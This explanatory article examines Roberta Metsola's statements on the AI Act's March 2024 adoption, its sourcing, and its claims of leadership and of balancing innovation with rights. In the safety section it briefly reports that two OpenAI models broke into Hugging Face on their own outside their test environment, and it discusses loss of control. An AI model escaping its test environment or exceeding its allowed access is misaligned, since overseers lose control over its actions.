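# Roberta Metsola's statements on the European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act in March 2024

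## The vote of 13 March 2024 and what Metsola said about it

Roberta Metsola, a centre-right politician from Malta, has been President of the European Parliament since January 2022. On 13 March 2024 the Parliament adopted the AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence systems in the European Union according to the risk they pose. 523 members (MEPs) voted in favour, 46 voted against and 49 abstained. Metsola welcomed the result in a post on the social network X and in a second statement that the German broadcaster DW quoted. She called the law "trailblazing" and "ground-breaking". She wrote that it meant leadership and innovation, and equally respect for fundamental rights (those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination).

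### The office and the law

MEPs elect the President from among themselves for two and a half years at a time. The President chairs the Parliament's sittings or hands over to one of fourteen vice-presidents, represents the Parliament to other institutions and the outside world, and signs the laws it adopts jointly with the member states' governments. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) shows Metsola doing this job the day before the AI vote. She opens the sitting at 9.01 and introduces the first debate. Later, while a colleague is chairing, an MEP blows a whistle during the voting. The colleague has him removed and leaves it to Metsola to consider sanctions.

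Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament as its rapporteurs, the MEPs who lead its work on a proposed law. They bargained with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Commission, which drafts EU laws, in three-way talks called trilogues. When the talks ended in December 2023, Benifei and Tudorache faced the press together with Carme Artigas for the Council's Spanish presidency and Thierry Breton for the Commission, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its announcement of the deal. Metsola's formal part in March was small. The resolution that MEPs passed with the law, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), instructs the President to forward the Parliament's position. She therefore praised the law as the Parliament's representative,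 not as someone who had negotiated it.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work and in schools. AI systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, must meet its main requirements. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have transparency duties, and providers of the most capable models have further duties. National authorities must set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms can develop and test AI before they sell it.

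The Commission proposed the law in 2021. The Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue began that evening, as IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported. The deal of December 2023 took 38 hours of talks, which Breton told MEPs was the longest trilogue negotiation in the history of the EU institutions. In the March 2024 vote, abstentions nearly halved from the June 2023 figure, while votes against rose from 28 to 46.

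The version MEPs voted on in March still needed translation and a check by the EU's legal experts, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). The corrected text returned to Parliament on 24 April and passed without objection. The Council approved it on 21 May, as EUbusiness' *EU gives final green light to first worldwide rules on AI* (2024) reported, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

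The AI Act's duties apply in stages. The plan in March 2024 was for the bans to start six months after entry into force, the rules on general-purpose models after 12, most of the rest after 24 and the high-risk obligations after 36. In June 2026 the Council approved moving the high-risk date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

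### The post on X

Metsola made two statements on the vote, and more sources quote the post than the other statement. The Irish news site Gript and CNBC Africa quote from it, as does IT Brew's *European parliament passes comprehensive AI legislation*, an article for IT professionals. The longest unbroken quotation is in *AI Act* (2024), a client note by the Maltese law firm Chetcuti Cauchi. None of the four prints the whole post, but their quotations overlap enough for a reader to reconstruct it.

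| Wording of the post | Who carries it |
|---|---|
| "Proud of Europe's trailblazing #AIAct" | Gript; CNBC Africa paraphrases it |
| "It means leadership, innovation & new avenues." | Chetcuti Cauchi; IT Brew in part |
| "But equally respect for fundamental rights." | Chetcuti Cauchi; IT Brew in part |
| "Artificial intelligence is already very much part of our daily lives." | All four |
| "Now, it will be part of our legislation too." | All four |

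The order is a fairly safe inference. Gript quotes the opening and then the last two sentences. Chetcuti Cauchi begins at "It means", and Gript's opening supplies what "it" refers to, though other words could have come between them. The differences in wording are trivial. Gript has "very much a part" where the others have "very much part", and IT Brew writes "and" instead of the ampersand.

However, some parts of the post are better sourced than others. Four outlets agree on the two closing sentences, which say only that AI is common and that there will now be a law about it. The more substantive middle of the post rests on Chetcuti Cauchi and on the fragments in IT Brew. The firm's note contains errors elsewhere. Its headline says MEPs voted "unanimously", although the text beneath gives the 46 votes against, and it wrongly reports the 49 abstentions as absences. But IT Brew has the same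 phrases in the same order, and there is no good reason to doubt them. Only Gript quotes "trailblazing" directly, though CNBC Africa reports that she described the Act as "trail-blazing".

Paraphrases of Metsola's post make a firmer claim than the post did. CNBC Africa's summary said the Act would enable innovation while safeguarding fundamental rights. Chetcuti Cauchi published almost the same sentence, with "protecting" for "safeguarding" and "pioneering" for "trail-blazing", which suggests that the firm was rewording a news report and not the post. Metsola wrote that the law "means" innovation and respect for rights, but did not say how it would produce either.

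The Italian news agency ANSA quotes Metsola in different words. In ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024), she is "proud" on behalf of the MEPs of an act "that combines leadership, innovation and the respect for fundamental rights". The quotation has the same elements as her post, except for the new avenues. Someone probably translated the post into Italian and someone else translated it back. The article also calls Metsola "he", which suggests that it wasn't checked closely. The post's "But equally" implies that leadership and innovation might conflict with rights and that rights need a separate mention, but "combines" loses that tension. ANSA's subheading also credits her with calling the vote a historic step, but the article includes no such words from her and attributes the phrase "historic day" to Benifei.

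### "Pioneering" and "safety"

*EU parliament adopts 'pioneering' rules on AI*, a news story on the Philippine site Inquirer.net, reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the Commission, welcomed a "pioneering framework for innovative AI, with clear guardrails" on X that day. A summary of the day might easily attribute the word "pioneering" to Metsola, but the story does not quote her at all.

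Speakers in the debate of 12 March also used the word "pioneering" or close equivalents. Tudorache called the EU's digital rules "truly historical, pioneering", the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky spoke of "pioneer work", and a Spanish and a Portuguese member of Metsola's own political group used the equivalent in their languages. Chetcuti Cauchi's paraphrase, "trailblazing", means much the same, but a direct quotation of Metsola needs "pioneering".

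Nothing in Metsola's reported words on the vote corresponds to "safety". The word comes from the European Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which opens by describing a law that "ensures safety and compliance with fundamental rights, while boosting innovation". It also mentions establishing Europe as a leader in the field. Her post shares the themes of leadership, innovation and fundamental rights, and the Parliament's communications staff may well have been working from one set of talking points. But the release quotes only the two rapporteurs, so it is good evidence of how the Parliament wanted people to understand the law, not of what Metsola said.

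### The statement after the vote

The second statement is more ambitious than the post and has weaker support. DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) quotes Metsola as saying that "our ground-breaking AI law" will allow Europeans to be "world leaders in digital and tech innovation based on EU democratic values". Her reason is that Europe "has the ability to set the tone worldwide and lead responsibly".

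DW dates the remark only to "after the vote". It credits its article to the news agencies AFP, dpa and AP without saying which supplied which part, so the quotation probably reached DW through an agency rather than a reporter in the room. Gript, IT Brew, CNBC Africa, Chetcuti Cauchi and ANSA do not carry it. The quotation is still credible, because DW is a serious outlet and the sentence sounds like Metsola's earlier statements. But it has only one source, while the post has several, so a careful writer would cite it as "quoted by DW".

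It is also unclear where she said it. She did not speak in the debate on the Act on 12 March. Marc Angel, a vice-president, was in the chair when it began and announced "the next ground-breaking topic of the AI Act". Another vice-president, Jan-Christoph Oetjen, took over after the first few speakers and stayed to the end. The agenda of the European Parliament (2024) for 13 March listed the Act among the votes between noon and one o'clock, along with a law on media freedom. The press reports do not mention who presided over the vote. "After the vote" could equally describe a remark from the chair, at a press conference or in a written statement.

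In the DW statement, Metsola claims that the law will make Europeans world leaders in innovation. In her post on X, she lists leadership as one of the things the Act "means", without saying what Europe leads in. The post also has a separate sentence on fundamental rights, whereas in the DW statement she refers only to "democratic values".

### The same phrases in 2023

Metsola had said most of this nine months earlier, at a press conference on 14 June 2023 after the vote on the negotiating position. According to IAPP, she said the first set of AI rules was "perfectly consistent with our will to be world leaders in digital innovation", and that this innovation would be based on "EU values such as privacy and respect for fundamental rights". The DW statement has the same structure, but adds "tech" and replaces privacy and fundamental rights with democracy.

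*EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation* (IR Magazine, 2023) includes more of Metsola's remarks from the same event. She said that MEPs could "all be proud" that Europe was leading in AI legislation, that innovation "opens up new possibilities", and that every advance in technology had to go together with fundamental rights and democratic values. Her March 2024 post repeats these themes of pride, leadership, new possibilities and rights, and only its last two sentences go beyond them. She also told reporters in 2023 that the Act would "no doubt be setting the global standard for years to come", and she stressed the need for "clear boundaries and limits" to AI, a point that does not appear in her reported words of March 2024.

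Metsola's statement to DW that the law would set the tone worldwide is milder than her June prediction of a global standard. The phrase does not appear in either report of the June press conference and may have been new in March. When the negotiators reached their deal in December, Anchorage Daily News' *EU reaches deal on landmark AI bill, racing ahead of US* (2023) also described the law as furthering Europe's leadership in regulating technology, after years of new laws on digital privacy, social media and online markets.

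Politicians often reuse their lines, and the repetition is the best evidence that DW's quotation is authentic. But Metsola's wording changed in two ways between June 2023 and March 2024. In June she said the rules were "consistent with" a will to lead in innovation, which is a modest claim because it is true of a great many laws. In March she said the law "will allow us" to lead, which is a prediction about what regulation will do for European technology. She had also been more exact in June, when she said that Europe was leading "in AI legislation". The word "leadership" in her X post covers both writing the first law of its kind and building the best products, which are separate achievements.

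The law had also changed. The Parliament's own text of June 2023 prohibited real-time biometric identification, the live recognition of people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera. The March 2024 text, a compromise with the governments, lets the police use such systems in listed situations and under safeguards. MEPs and civil rights groups were divided at the time over whether this compromise was acceptable. Metsola spoke of respect for fundamental rights in the same terms before and after it, so her words do not show what she thought of it.

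### Eight days later

Metsola next brought up the Act in connection with disinformation, rather than innovation or leadership in technology. On 21 March 2024, 77 days before the European elections, she addressed the heads of state and government at the European Council in Brussels, as the President of the Parliament customarily does when they meet. One of her themes was disinformation from actors hostile to the EU. In the European Parliament's *Metsola at the European Council*, a summary published by her office, she names the Union's legislative tools against it: the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms; the AI Act; and the new rules on political advertising and media freedom.

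That list names the AI Act without explanation, presumably because the Act requires clear labels on deepfakes, meaning artificial or manipulated images, audio and video. But the Act was of little use for the coming campaign. The elections took place from 6 to 9 June 2024, nearly two months before it entered into force, and under the March 2024 timetable the labelling rule would not apply until two years after entry into force. In the debate of 12 March, Breton had told MEPs that more than 350 organisations had joined a voluntary pact to apply the main provisions early, and that the law would therefore help to protect that year's elections immediately. Metsola did not mention the pact, but she added that legislation was not enough and that the EU had to "engage better online".

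In the speech, Metsola also asked the leaders to be honest about where the Union could have done better, including "where our bureaucracy has pushed people away". She did not connect this criticism with the AI Act. By the end of October she was making that connection, and Euronews (2024) reported her questioning the law she had been proud of in March.

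## The claim that the law is pioneering and makes Europe a leader

In her statements on the vote, Metsola conflates three kinds of leadership: passing a law before anyone else, writing rules that others adopt, and building the best technology. Influence over rules does not guarantee success in technology. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 changed privacy practice far beyond Europe, but American companies dominated digital markets before it and still do.

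The statement that DW quoted turns these kinds of leadership into an argument. With its missing step written in, it runs as follows:

1. Europe has a ground-breaking AI law.
2. Europe is able to set the tone worldwide.
3. A region that sets the tone on rules will also lead in the technology.
4. So the law will allow Europeans to be world leaders in digital innovation.

Metsola did not state the third line, but her conclusion depends on it, and the history of the GDPR is evidence against it. She could reply that by "allow" she meant only that the law leaves room for European firms to lead, but then the law is no reason to expect that they will.

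### First to legislate

China had binding rules on generative AI before the EU did. Its Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, seven months before the Parliament's vote, and apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. These companies must train their models on lawfully obtained data, label synthetic images and video, and keep output within the state's content rules. Earlier Chinese rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. *The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024), published by the London think tank Chatham House on the day of the vote, pointed out that the EU was not the only early mover, and that China was also making headway with technical standards and exporting them in products such as autonomous vehicles.

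Each of these Chinese measures deals with one kind of technology, whereas the AI Act covers hiring software, medical devices, police cameras and chatbots in a single statute. Metsola's claim therefore holds if narrowed to say that the AI Act was the first comprehensive binding law on AI across sectors. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* more cautiously calls it "one of the first binding AI regulations worldwide", which is safer if the reader does not know what "comprehensive" excludes.

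South Korea's government disputes even the qualified version of the claim. The country's parliament passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the whole law took effect on 22 January 2026. The government calls it the world's first comprehensive set of AI laws, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), which adds that the law took full effect sooner than the EU's phased Act. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, puts the EU first. The EU adopted its law first, but Yoo's headline is wrong about full implementation, since the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will not start until December 2027.

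Some of the people involved valued being first for its own sake. "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law," Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the Parliament, said in a 2025 interview for GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*. He acknowledged growing pains but said the law was designed to evolve.

### How EU rules spread

The influence of EU rules abroad is usually called the Brussels effect, an idea that the legal scholar Anu Bradford developed. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two routes. Other governments may copy an EU law because they respect the EU as a regulator, as California did with its 2018 privacy act and Brazil with its 2020 data protection law. Or companies may voluntarily apply the EU standard everywhere, as Apple and Google did with much of the GDPR. Companies do this only if they cannot afford to leave the European market and if a separate version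 for Europe would cost more than one strict version worldwide.

A foreign company's compliance with the AI Act inside Europe doesn't show that the standard has spread beyond Europe, because the Act applies to anyone who sells AI there, wherever the company is based. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this extraterritorial reach as a separate effect and complains that people use the term loosely for all of them.

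Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, wrote on X in March 2024 that "Europe is NOW a global standard-setter in AI", according to The Next Web's *EU finally adopts AI Act, marking a ‘new era’ for artificial intelligence* (2024). DW quotes him more narrowly, with "in trustworthy AI" instead of "in AI". Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web that the EU had set the "de facto" standard and that other regions could "only play catch-up". Chatham House was less sure. It cited the GDPR as the precedent, since Meta and Microsoft had updated their services within two years, but warned that other countries might not want to alienate the industry. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published while the law was still a draft, had forecast only "a limited Brussels Effect".

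Breton's "now" was premature because the Act was not yet in force and no company had changed a product to comply with it. Metsola's claim that Europe "has the ability" to set the tone is easier to defend because it describes only what Europe can do.

Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy law had decades of settled principles to draw on, whereas regulators everywhere are still unsure what the risks of AI are. The Act is also largely procedural and leaves much for later guidance, so other countries have less finished text to copy. He expects governments to borrow from one another, with the EU as one source among several.

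### What other governments have done

South Korea's law is the best evidence for European influence. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes it as following "in the footsteps" of the EU's Act and a Colorado state law. Its transparency duties for generative and "high-impact" AI, and its safety requirements for the most advanced models, are similar to those in the AI Act.

South Korea's law is much lighter, however, and seems to adopt the EU's categories without most of the enforcement. Developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with a ministry and need no outside audit, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU's can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The South Korean government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, according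 to Yoo. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, describes a framework that combines promotion of the industry with "baseline obligations".

Few other countries have gone that far. In a survey from about 2025, CEPA found that Peru had passed laws similar to the EU's, while Canada and Brazil had drafted similar bills but had not passed them. Norway was adopting the AI Act, as it routinely does with single-market law because it belongs to the European Economic Area. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches.

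American states have taken their own approach to regulating AI. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes duties related to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU rules, according to research summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026). California and the EU are regulating the same companies for similar reasons, but that does not mean California copied the EU's law.

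Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. They trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the AI Act. So the EU has had some success in setting the tone, if that means supplying the vocabulary, but very little in getting other governments to adopt its obligations.

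### What the developers have done

Companies have given Metsola's claim more support than governments have. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make the leading Chinese models, are not on the list. Neither is Meta, which said that the rules stifled innovation, as Kroet and Hess (2025) reported. Meta later signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

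Most of the leading American developers have thus accepted the EU's terms, but they had regulatory incentives in Europe to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Whether signing the code changes anything outside Europe depends on how easily a company can comply differently in each market, and Schwab and colleagues report arguments on both sides. The GDPR made companies rebuild their data systems, after which a weaker parallel system for other countries would have saved them nothing. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the legal minimum. On the other hand, the code's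 safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that tests and secures a model for Europe has already done the work for every other market. The second argument seems right for the safety chapter, which only the makers of the most advanced models need, but much less so for transparency and copyright.

There is little direct evidence that companies have changed their behaviour. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found GDPR terms throughout the privacy policies of chatbot makers but only "faint traces" of the AI Act. Only Mistral referred to the Act explicitly. This is a narrow test, because the Act's duties for models had only just begun to apply and most of them would not show up in a privacy policy.

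*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a mid-2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, is more optimistic, though it acknowledges that "influence is not the same as impact". It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But multinationals that sell in Europe have to deal with the Act anyway, and mentioning it in a company report may have no effect on their products elsewhere.

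### Leadership in the technology

Europe is clearly behind in developing models. Schwab and colleagues count the EU among the jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Outside estimates indicate that, as of 30 July 2026, no EU-based company had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though Mistral came closest. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* gives an older count, apparently for 2024, of 40 large foundation models from American companies, 15 from Chinese companies and three from EU companies. The National (2026) reported in August that between 70% and 80% of Europeans use American models. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that when von der Leyen spoke in September of Europe shaping the AI race, sceptical MEPs objected that most leading developers were based elsewhere.

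Computing capacity is one of the main bottlenecks. The Commission wants seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres with advanced chips. In July 2026 it invited bids, with €10 billion of public money behind them. By November the plan had "yet to fully take off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*) because member states were fighting over the EU's next long-term budget.

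That meeting, on 13 November 2026, two and a half years after Metsola's statement, was the EU leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, and much of it was about catching up. António Costa, the President of the European Council, said that Europe had to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and find more investment. Von der Leyen expected the gigafactories to mobilise about €30 billion, but said that Europe's wider technological independence would require €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a Danish agency report, quotes her as saying that Europe creates more AI start-ups than the United States and that its manufacturers hold large amounts of high-quality data, but that many start-ups lack finance and the large investments in chips and computing power are still missing.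 In the same report, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, says that Europe is well placed to write the necessary regulation.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, was blunter. On 30 November he presented a blueprint that warned of Europe "falling further behind" without immediate action, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported. He also wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. A group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same figure in September, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). Vestager had helped to present the AI Act as a commissioner in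 2021.

### Trust and "EU democratic values"

Metsola's best defence is that people and companies will use AI more readily if they trust it, so trusted rules could help European firms. Bradford has argued that the EU could gain a commercial advantage if consumers prefer AI that meets high standards. Crum adds that companies cannot create enough trust by themselves, so they have an interest in a regulator that vouches for their products. Lisa Monaco, Microsoft's president of global affairs, told GZERO Media, in a series that Microsoft sponsors, that "people won't use technology that they don't trust".

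The share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In Dublin, von der Leyen gave a figure of 37%, which may be newer or use a broader definition. She had said in August that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to their American competitors.

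These figures are hard to credit to the AI Act. Most of its duties did not yet apply in 2025, and the boom in generative AI would have raised adoption with or without a law. Adoption also varies widely between countries covered by the same Act. In 2025, 42% of Danish businesses used AI but only 5.2% of Romanian ones, according to TIM and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Nor does adoption measure leadership in innovation, since a Danish firm that subscribes to an American chatbot raises the European adoption figures while the revenue goes to an American company.

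Metsola also limited her claim. She spoke of innovation "based on EU democratic values", which could mean that Europe will lead in AI that respects rights and that people can trust. This is a more plausible ambition than overtaking OpenAI or Google, but the claim risks being true by definition, since nobody else is trying to build AI on specifically EU values. It would become a real claim about leadership if customers, especially outside Europe, chose European products because of the rules behind them. Snabe's blueprint comes closest to suggesting that they might. It lists Europe's focus on safety as a strength, along with its industrial expertise and data, and proposes certifying AI models. But this is still a forecast, and the blueprint also calls for simpler rules.

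## The claim that the law balances innovation with fundamental rights and safety

Metsola's reported remarks on the March 2024 vote do not contain the word "balance". She listed innovation and then, after "But equally", respect for fundamental rights. Others supplied the word. ANSA wrote of a "delicate balance" between the two, and the European Parliamentary Research Service, in *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024), credited MEPs with working towards "the right balance". The word can mean three different things here:

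- **Both aims at once.** The same rule helps innovation and protects rights, for example because people buy AI that they trust.
- **A trade-off.** More protection means less innovation, and legislators pick a point between them.
- **A limit.** Rights come first, and companies may innovate freely inside the boundaries that rights set.

Metsola's March wording best fits the idea that the law serves both aims at once, because she puts them on the same level with "equally" and mentions no sacrifice of either. Her "But" is also compatible with a trade-off. In June 2023 she had spoken of a limit, calling rights the "one thing we cannot compromise on", according to *MEPs approved the first set of Regulations on Risk Management* (2023), on the Bulgarian news site Novinite. The quotation may have been translated into Bulgarian and back, so the exact words are uncertain, but IR Magazine also reported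 her call for clear boundaries and limits.

All three ideas appear in Article 1 of the adopted text, under which the law is to promote trustworthy AI and support innovation "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. The bans in Article 5 are limits, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls "red lines". Other articles involve a trade-off. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the benefits as well as the harm of a use of AI before adding it to the high-risk list. But Article 7 also sets a limit, because the Commission may not take a use off the list if that would lower the overall level of protection.

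### What "safety" means in the Act

The Act does not define safety, but it mostly uses the word in the ordinary sense of product safety. For example, an AI system in a surgical robot should not injure the patient. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The Act also addresses "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. This risk comes specifically from a model's advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, still includes this threshold. A developer must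 notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

AI safety researchers often use "safety" differently, to mean whether people can keep control of AI systems that may become more capable than they are. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems by someone who can understand the system, overrule it and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. That suits software that ranks CVs or reads scans, because it will not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. It is an open question whether the button would still work with very capable systems.

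The Act deals with that question only through systemic risk. Its definition of systemic risk does not mention control, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the risks that developers of these models must address. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. Developers must therefore look for the problem, but nobody yet has a reliable solution that a law could prescribe.

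In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and that he urged the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to use its powers more actively. The Act is not clear about such accidents. Article 2 exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, which helps innovation, but Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from development.

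### The provisions behind each aim

| Aim | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | 5 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images |
| Fundamental rights | 26, 27 | Duties on users of high-risk systems to inform people and, for some users, to assess the effect on rights |
| Fundamental rights | 85, 86 | Rights to complain to an authority and to have a decision explained |
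| Safety and rights | 9 to 17 | Duties on providers of high-risk systems, from risk management to quality control |
| Safety and rights | 51 to 55 | Transparency for general-purpose models, and risk assessment for those with systemic risk |
| Innovation | 2, 57 | Exemption for research, and regulatory sandboxes |
| Innovation | 11, 17, 63 | Simpler paperwork for small firms |
| Enforcement of all three | 99, 101 | Fines |

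The Act's highest fines are for breaking one of its bans. A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For most other breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the same source. For small firms and start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

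### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, and then lists exceptions. Suppose that officers want to scan faces at a railway station to find a missing child. Under the adopted text they would have to clear these hurdles:

1. Their country must have passed a law that allows such searches. Each member state decides this for itself and may be stricter than the Act.
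2. The purpose must be on the list. The Act permits searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. It also permits the prevention of an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and the search for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The missing child qualifies, but a pickpocket would not.
3. The force must have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and entered the system in an EU database. In an emergency it can register afterwards.
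4. A judge or an independent authority must approve the search in advance, with limits on time, place and people. In an emergency the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete everything.
5. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They cannot take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of a match alone, and they must report the search to two supervisory authorities.

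These are real safeguards, though the emergency rule weakens the fourth. Most searches for a missing child are urgent, so approval after the fact could become routine.

The Parliament had wanted much more in June 2023. *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), by ECNL, a European group that campaigns on civil society law, set out the Parliament's position on the day of that vote. The table compares that position with the law MEPs adopted nine months later.

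| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted text, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Full ban | Ban with exceptions for police |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Ban, unless a judge approves it for a serious crime | High-risk use; a judge or administrative authority must usually approve it, at the latest within 48 hours |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education |
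| Assessment of the effect on rights | All users of high-risk systems | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some uses in credit and insurance |
| National security | No exemption from rights safeguards | Outside the Act |

In June 2023, the Parliament treated fundamental rights as a reason to ban live facial recognition entirely. The March 2024 text instead requires a judge to weigh the harm a search could prevent against its effect on everyone whose face the camera records. Defenders of the change can point out that a full ban would also have forbidden a search for a missing child.

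But this trade-off is between rights and public security, the interest that gained most between the two votes. Metsola's pairing of innovation and rights leaves it out. According to ECNL, her group, the centre-right European People's Party, had tried at the last minute in June 2023 to add far-reaching exceptions to the ban. The compromise therefore moved the law in the direction her group had wanted.

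### A start-up that sells a hiring tool

A start-up with ten employees and a turnover of €2 million might sell software that ranks job applicants. The European Parliament's summary of the adopted text confirms that the high-risk list includes recruitment tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6 exempts software that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format. The start-up cannot use this exemption because its software profiles applicants, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

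Before selling the tool, the start-up must identify the risks to applicants and reduce them. Its training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must check the data for bias. If it cannot detect bias any other way, it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to do so, under strict conditions. It must test the tool against metrics it set beforehand, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and tell customers how accurate the tool is. It then assesses its own compliance, with no outside auditor, affixes the CE mark and registers the product. It must keep the documents for ten years and monitor how the tool performs in use.

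Employers who buy the tool must also assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for an explanation and complain to the national authority. A city council would also have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but a supermarket would not.

In return, the start-up can fill in a simplified documentation form, and its quality management need only be proportionate to its size. The original Act reserved a simpler version of quality management for microenterprises, and this firm narrowly misses that category. The 2026 amendments extend the simpler version to small and medium-sized firms, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The start-up can also apply to join a regulatory sandbox, where the authority explains what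 the law requires and writes a report that the firm can later use as evidence of compliance. If the firm follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage.

Industry groups say compliance is expensive. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article that argues the industry's case, reports a 2025 estimate by the German AI Association that compliance would cost about €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for app developers, cites Commission assessments that compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. It adds that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper.

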